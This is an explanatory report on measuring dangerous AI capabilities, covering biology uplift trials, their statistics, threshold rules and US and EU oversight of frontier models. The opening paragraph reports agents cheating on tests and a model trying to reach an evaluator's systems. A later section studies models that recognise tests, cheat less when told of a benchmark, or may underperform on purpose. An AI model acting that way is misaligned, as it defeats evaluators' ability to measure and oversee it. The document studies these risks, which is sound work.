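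An agent can also get the right result in the wrong way, for example by finding the answer in a file instead of breaking into the network. UK AISI uses a monitor to look for such cheating, but treats the monitor's counts as minimums because it may miss cases. In one cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A scorer would record that run as a failure, even though the model had done something more worrying than the task required.

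### Uplift and its margin of error

Randomised trials come closest to measuring uplift, which is the success rate with AI (*p₁*) minus the rate with ordinary tools (*p₀*). Researchers also report it as a ratio, *p₁* / *p₀*.

The percentage-point difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the same result. A rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent is an uplift of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 2. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has the same ratio but adds only one success per thousand attempts. A rise from 60 to 90 per cent has a smaller ratio, 1.5, but adds 300 successes per thousand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the colloquial label "uplift study" as a main term because it does not specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

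Suppose 40 beginners attempt a laboratory task, 20 of them with AI. Seven succeed with AI and four without, so the rates are 35 and 20 per cent and the uplift is 15 points. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.139, or 13.9 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the result to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

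| People in each group | Success without AI | Success with AI | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | −12 to +42 points | 0.6 to 5.1 |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) | +6 to +24 points | 1.3 to 2.4 |

The small trial showed "no significant effect" because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. But the data are also compatible with an uplift of 42 percentage points and with a fivefold increase in the success rate. If AI doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect about seven times in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 80 people in each group.

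Many early trials were much too small for their null results to be reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks since 2023. RAND found no significant uplift when it compared 15 teams in 2024, and neither did Anthropic in a trial with 30 experts that year. A laboratory pilot in 2025 had five people in each group, so even three successes in one group and none in the other would not have been statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.17). Another study reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only as descriptive figures.

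### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models.

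Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each, without human guidance on the tasks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic code.

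The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the study. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

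Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The forecasters had, on the whole, overestimated these rates. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. But the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

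The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended because the tasks were harder than they expected. They chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

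The AI group did better on some individual measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison leaves out those who gave up and is one of several the researchers made. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

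Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together, the measures suggest that AI gave a modest benefit, mostly by helping people get started. Getting further before failing could be a real advantage for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

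The participants' experience may explain why AI did not help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. For the assembly task, people with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

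The Frontier Model Forum partly funded the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers say funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure before participants started work, so it would have been hard to pick a convenient result afterwards.

The age of the models is now a more serious limitation, because those available at the start of the trial are about a year and a half old. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The 2025 trial cannot confirm or refute that judgement. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends repeating such trials every six months and says the main barrier is a shortage of people who can run them,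 more than cost.

### Larger effects on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), which came out in the same month, found much larger uplift, but on computer-based tasks. It compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest ones. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

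The difference between the two results likely comes from the tasks. A model can write the answer to a computer problem, so the novice only has to recognise and submit it, whereas in the laboratory the novice still has to keep the cells alive. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because both studies used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, which tested whether the company's new model, Beam, would help novices plan a dangerous biological task more than another AI model, Kimi K3, does. Graders checked the plans against 14 features that a successful protocol should have. The study was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

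Comparing a new model with one people can already download is a reasonable way to estimate what the new release would add, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. If novices succeed 10 per cent of the time with the internet, 40 per cent with Kimi K3 and 42 per cent with Beam, Beam's uplift is 2 percentage points over Kimi K3 and 32 over the internet. A series of developers could each report a small increase over the previous model while the total grew very large. Evaluators can track the total by including an internet-only group in every trial, though they would need more participants.

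### From one step to a whole attack

An attacker has to complete a whole threat pathway, which is the sequence of steps that leads to a given harm. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each step, given success at all the earlier ones. For three steps,

P(all three) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

The word "given" makes a big difference. Imagine that 1,000 people attempt an attack that requires planning, producing a weapon and using it. With ordinary tools, 200 of them can make a workable plan. With AI, 800 can, but AI does not help with production or use. The 200 who could plan unaided also have some laboratory skill, and 2 per cent of them manage production. The 600 who needed AI to plan have much less skill, and only 0.1 per cent of them manage it.

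| | Ordinary tools | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make a workable plan | 200 | 800 |
| Produce the weapon | 4 | 4.6 |
| Use it successfully (25% of those who produce it) | 1 | 1.15 |
| Overall chance of success | 0.1% | 0.115% |

AI has quadrupled the success rate at planning, an uplift of 60 percentage points. But it has raised the overall chance of success by only 0.015 percentage points, to 1.15 times its earlier level, because production is still the obstacle. An analyst who applied the original 2 per cent to all 800 planners would wrongly conclude that the overall risk had also quadrupled.

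The same calculation gives a reason not to dismiss the planning result. If automated laboratories later let every planner reach the 2 per cent rate, 16 people would produce the weapon instead of 4.6, and most of them would owe their plans to AI. Small improvements across many steps also multiply, so an improvement by a factor of 1.4 on each of five steps becomes a factor of 5.4 overall. Testing one step at a time could miss both effects, especially if different teams test the steps and nobody combines their results.

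The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed seem to have reasoned along these lines. They predicted that if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses capability results to estimate annual deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. This kind of calculation requires a stated assumption at every step, so critics can dispute a particular number instead of the whole conclusion. But the result is no better than its weakest assumptions, and the report acknowledges that the underlying evidence needs to improve.

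### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation affects trials with people as well as tests of models alone. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although showing the model a photograph is an obvious way to find out what has gone wrong with a dish of cells.

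Evaluators can address weak elicitation by training participants more thoroughly, adding tools or having skilled prompters do the test. Heavier use alone may not be enough, since people in the Active Site trial who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Weak elicitation isn't an error when the test is meant to measure what an ordinary beginner can do with AI today, because the beginner's clumsy prompts are part of what is being measured. It is a serious flaw in a worst-case estimate, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results for that purpose.

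A test of a model with public weights can go out of date quickly. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic team that excluded certain viruses from a genetic model's training data. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data about such viruses. A test of the original version would have missed any abilities the further training added.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. On a 200-question test, scores of 96 and 98 per cent differ by four answers, a gap that a few mistakes in the answer key could explain. Comparing models with experts only postpones the problem, since a model that beats nearly all the experts has little room left to improve on that measure.

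The usual remedy is to write harder questions, which separate the models again. But an author trying to make a model fail may ask about obscure facts that an attacker would never need. Longer practical tasks are a better replacement, although they cost more and fewer people can grade them.

When models did badly on basic questions about laboratory methods, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Once those questions are saturated, meaning every leading model passes, the developer can't make that argument and has to either run a more expensive test or add safeguards without running one.

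### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

The harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work may be easier than the work itself. Active Site gave participants a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also did the tasks separately, so they didn't have to use the product of one in the next, and the researchers simplified the DNA assembly.

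But the trial was harder than real life in other ways. Participants could work only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for advice, limits that a determined attacker wouldn't accept. GovAI concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Evaluators can check a stand-in task by giving it to people whose skill they already know. If trained scientists fail, the task is measuring something other than the intended skill, and if most beginners pass, it is too easy. After its trial, for example, Active Site had to lower the pass mark for producing the virus to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. The researchers made this change before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have deliberately favoured either one.

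Trials with experts would address a different weakness, which is that a beginner who grows cells successfully is still a long way from making a weapon. A trained biologist may lack only one or two of the necessary skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to gain the skills they lack, and that specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. These trials are harder to design because experts are expensive, scarce and already good at the easy tasks.

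### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that the model mistakes a test for real use. Because the figure concerns alignment evaluations, it does not show that the model hid any ability in tests of chemistry, biology or hacking.

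A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. From the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The blogger objects that the company says little about how those choices changed, or by how much. Without this, readers can't tell whether the test results are too favourable or too harsh.

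*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7 per cent when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took only a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

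A model may deliberately give worse answers in a capability test. To address this, evaluators can make their tests look more like ordinary work, examine the model's internal activity, or train it on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. The problem may be smaller in trials where people use the model, since a student's question about dying cells looks much the same in a trial as in a university course. Evaluators can also run the same capability test with and without obvious signs that it is a test, and compare the scores. A large gap would be good evidence that the model was holding back, but similar scores could mean that it recognised both versions as tests.

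## From a test result to a decision

A test score affects safety only when someone with authority acts on it. A threshold rule sets that action in advance, so officials and companies do not have to negotiate it after an alarming result. In June 2026 the United States adopted such a rule for the cyber capabilities of AI models, but the threshold is secret and developers can decline to take part.

### Measure, compare, designate, act

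A threshold rule has four steps. Someone measures a capability, compares the result with the threshold, designates the model if it scores too high, and then takes whatever action the rule attaches to that designation. Different bodies can be responsible for different steps, and even an excellent test is of little use if nobody has the power to take the final step.

OpenAI carried out all four steps itself in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly, but at first it would limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The action can therefore be a restriction on access rather than a ban. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the comparison and picked the consequence while it was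 hoping to sell shares to the public.

### False alarms and misses

A threshold rule can restrict a model that would have added little danger (a false alarm) or let a dangerous one through (a miss). Because tests are imperfect, some harmless models will outscore some dangerous ones, so no threshold can eliminate both errors.

Suppose officials test 1,000 biological design tools, of which 100 are dangerous. The harmless tools score 40 points on average and the dangerous ones 65. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points.

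| Threshold | False alarms (of 900 harmless tools) | Misses (of 100 dangerous tools) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 450 | 2 |
| 50 | 182 | 11 |
| 60 | 43 | 34 |
| 70 | 6 | 66 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 avoids flagging 139 harmless tools but lets through another 23 dangerous ones. Whether that is better depends on how bad each error is. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, 60 is the best of the four thresholds. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the best threshold is 50, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the best is 40.

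The same reasoning applies to a single tool. If *p* is the probability that it is dangerous, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, officials should restrict it when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous tool is twenty times as bad as restricting a harmless one, decision-makers should restrict any tool with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Most of the tools near that threshold would be harmless, and their developers would have reason to object. Scientists can estimate *p*, the chance that a tool is dangerous, but *M* and *F*, the harms of a miss and a false alarm, depend on how a society values a delayed vaccine against a small chance of an epidemic. An expert body that proposes a threshold has made that value judgement for everyone else, even if it presents the number as a technical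 finding.

A better test reduces both kinds of error. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 12 points to 8, a threshold of 50 would produce 95 false alarms and 3 misses. Spending money on testing may therefore do more good than arguing at length about where to set the threshold.

### If-then rules for biological tools

The National Academies' 2025 study recommended that the Defense Department and CAISI's predecessor develop an if-then strategy for AI in biology. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in a later workshop also liked the idea. They wanted concrete triggers tied to responses that officials had chosen beforehand, and measurable signs of risk rather than broad hypothetical scenarios.

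In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) and five RAND colleagues developed a framework that identifies hazardous capabilities specialised biological tools might have, sets a risk threshold for each, and matches it to policy responses. Some of these responses are preparations that officials can make before a tool crosses the threshold.

Such a rule might cover tools that predict a dangerous trait of a virus from its genes. Evaluators could test the tools on a harmless stand-in virus and count how often the predictions match laboratory results. The numbers below are invented.

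| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a large dataset linking the genes of such viruses to the trait | Evaluators test new tools for this ability every three months |
| A tool predicts the trait correctly 40% of the time | Agencies draft access rules, and companies that make DNA to order prepare to screen for the tool's designs |
| A tool predicts it correctly 60% of the time | The developer limits the tool to verified users, and the DNA companies start screening |
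| Someone releases a tool at that level for anyone to download | Agencies rely on DNA screening and on detecting outbreaks early, since access rules can no longer contain the tool |

The 40 per cent trigger exists because responses take time. If the best score rises by four points a month and the response takes five months to prepare, work has to begin when the score is 20 points below the danger level. If scores rise twice as fast, the gap has to be 40 points. A threshold that looked cautious when officials set it can leave them too little time a year later, so they have to revise it as progress speeds up.

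People who disagree about the future can still agree on if-then rules. A sceptic who thinks no tool will reach 60 per cent can accept the last two rows because, on that view, they will never apply. The rules work less well for dangers that nobody has listed, and they require someone to keep measuring. Lee and colleagues found no existing mechanism that ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, although the Academies had asked two agencies to work on one in 2025.

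There may still be time to build it. Another RAND report recommends nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, and its lead author said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its threshold rule is in section 3, and several other clauses affect how the rule works.

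| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2(d) | The Treasury, the NSA and others form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
| 3, opening | The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA have 60 days to build the testing process and the framework for developers |
| 3(a) | A classified benchmarking process assesses "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" |
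| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners" |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models |
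| 4 | The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |
| 5(a) | The order does not reduce the powers that agencies already have by law |
| 5(c) | The order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government in court |

Clause 3(a) gives the decisive role to the director of the NSA. The order's text on the White House website directs agencies to determine the threshold and has the NSA's director make "such a determination". Read strictly, that phrase covers only the choice of threshold, but most readers think it also covers designating individual models, a job no other official has.

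The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The list does not include the director of NIST, which houses CAISI, the government's own testing institute. NIST has a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, but the order does not require the NSA to ask NIST or CAISI about a particular determination.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would have it before the public does. Press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release, but it could end weeks before a public launch, and the developer might change the model in between. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump had declined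 to sign in May, allowed 90 days.

The rule does not cover the fourth step. Designation makes a model eligible for government access and early sharing, but the order does not specify what officials should do if they find something alarming during the 30 days. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that agencies would have to use existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

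### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials discussed it at the White House on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and did not plan to publish it. The administration completed the framework that month. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

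Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. One of her sources said the last two terms had no clear definition. Developers would submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies would review it. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it.

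That last condition would address a real problem, because a developer can use an unreleased model inside the company long before anyone outside sees it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on such a model. But the review begins when the model is almost ready to launch, so most of the internal use may already have happened.

Because the framework is limited to closed models, it would miss some capable models no matter how much testing improved. If the reports are right, it would cover Anthropic's Mythos 5 but leave out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's tests and is easier for a criminal to get. The limit has a practical basis, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to hand its model to the NSA, and once a model is published there is no release left to delay. The government could still test such models, as CAISI has done, and warn network defenders.

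"State of the art" is also an awkward criterion because it changes as models improve. A model that met it in August might no longer meet it by December, despite being just as able to break into a hospital's computer systems. A fixed capability threshold would keep covering later models at that level, but the number of models covered would grow every month.

### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump signed two documents about AI. The first, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changed CAISI's title and made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law. The renaming does not change the cyber threshold.

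The second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals with safety. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, was not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

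- internal controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

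The commitment on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached external systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord covers chemistry and biology, which the June order leaves out, and it adds an outside audit. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company whose controls were designed to do little could pass. The auditor reports to the board, whose members have a duty to shareholders. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

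Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

Despite the bar on licensing in clause 3(c), people still dispute whether the United States now licenses AI models because of what the government did outside section 3. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before letting them return. Clause 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and clause 5(a) preserves the agencies' other powers, so the bar did not prevent the export controls.

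In July, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

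Lawyers had expected something like this. In June, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but stressed how much institutional machinery it creates. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.

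The evidence for export controls in June is strong, but the claim that officials choose who gets access depends mainly on unnamed sources. This evidence is enough to explain why a large US developer would find it hard to refuse a review. A company that has watched the government pull a rival's product will probably submit its next model, whatever the order calls the process. But the system does not require every developer to get permission, as licensing would, and the NSA may never contact a small company or one that publishes its weights.

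Critics also object to how the system came about. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that it rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and has to defend the final rule in court. An open licensing law would impose heavier duties on companies, but they would know what they had to show. Under the present system, a developer can feel strong pressure to meet criteria it has never seen. Smaller companies also worry that customers will come to prefer models that look government-approved.

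### One agency as author and examiner

The NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that this arrangement weakens the framework because nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes two changes.

First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government. Liu names MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's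 programme for approving cloud services.

Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. No public document currently sets out how a bank or a power company could qualify. Partners can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals have a comparable one. With published criteria, a rejected applicant could see what it lacked, and reporters could check whether the list of partners favoured friends of the administration.

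The proposal for partners is easier to accept, because describing what kind of organisation qualifies reveals nothing about how to hack. The proposal for assessors has the weakness that the centres are independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, for example. An assessor that depends on the department for its next contract may hesitate to contradict it. It would help to have two centres test the same model separately and to report any disagreements between them to a congressional committee.

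There are good reasons for the NSA to have a large role. Few other agencies know as much about breaking into computers, and it can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are doing. However, the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds flaws. The order requires appropriate limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but outsiders can't see those limits either.

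Some members of Congress would move the work elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led framework. She says this would let people see and question that oversight.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

A public benchmark would have serious disadvantages. Later models might train on its questions, criminals could learn from it which skills the government fears most, and a developer could adjust a model to score just under the threshold. If the NSA based some of the tasks on intelligence about real attacks, publishing them might also reveal how it had learned of those attacks.

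Speed is the other argument for keeping the process small. A developer may release several models in the time it takes to write a regulation, while a few officials with clearances can change a classified test in days. A short review also gets useful tools to defenders sooner.

Secrecy makes outsiders less likely to catch the NSA wrongly passing a model than wrongly designating one, even though a wrong pass is more dangerous. If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the developer will learn of it and can complain, at least privately. If it wrongly passes a model, the developer has no reason to object, and outside experts who might have noticed the mistake do not know that the model passed or what the test was.

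Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only tech companies know what is in it. These criticisms apply more to the framework than to the test questions. The White House could publish the definitions, the procedure and the number of models it has reviewed without revealing any of the questions. It could also have a panel with security clearances retest a sample of the models that passed, and publish how often the panel disagreed with the original result.

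The review process also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details and data on cyber threats could attract attackers. Theft of the models under review would be worse than a leak of the benchmark.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The European Union keeps the expert judgement and the legal power in separate bodies. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel must give its reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".

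The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, test the model, or have independent experts test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to do any of this. But the experts who issue alerts choose when to raise a concern, whereas the OPCW's advisers need the Director-General to give them a question.

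Under the EU's public threshold, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The amount of computation is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A small model that is very good at hacking could fall below the threshold. The panel's alerts partly correct for this, because the Commission can use an alert as grounds to designate such a model.

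It is unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts. Even if it is active, its experts, unlike the NSA, have no right to 30 days with an unreleased model and may have to work from public evidence. The EU process is better at exposing a mistake in the rule, but evaluators may see a dangerous model sooner under the US process.

### Who hears about a dangerous finding

In software security, researchers customarily tell the company about a flaw first and publish after it is fixed. This practice does not suit dangerous AI capabilities very well. The developer can add safeguards to its own model, but another developer's model may have the same capability within months, and the organizations that need to prepare could be hospitals, DNA companies or banks.

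In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed a system of coordinated disclosure for dual-use capabilities. Developers and outside testers would report worrying evidence to a central coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible to act. Some of the reporting could be compulsory.

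A related proposal from 2026 would create an AI threat fusion centre to pool information from many sources, as the centres that US states set up after the September 2001 attacks do with police and intelligence reports. Pooling would matter most when no single report is alarming. For example, one company may see a user asking about a synthesis, and a laboratory in another state may see an odd order, but neither can tell that they are dealing with the same person. However, a centre that collects more information will also hold more private information about innocent users.

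The clearinghouse the White House launched in July does part of this work, but it handles only software flaws. A tester who found that a model could help with a biological weapon would need to report it elsewhere. Under the September accord, such findings go to the company's board.

### The cryptography dispute

In late 2026 the government and two AI companies had to decide what to do with a dangerous finding about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secure. No existing rule covered the finding.

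Anthropic had published some results of this kind without trouble. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

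Later results worried the NSA more. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. The *Financial Times* reported that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies, rather than Anthropic's recently published papers, had prompted a warning from the NSA that week. Faisal (2026) describes both reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Rumours had already spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, a system that protects much of the internet, but RSA-2048, a standard version, was not broken.

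In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies confirmed that they had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A day later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both could be partly right, because an agency can ask two companies to stop one line of research without trying to slow the technology as a whole.

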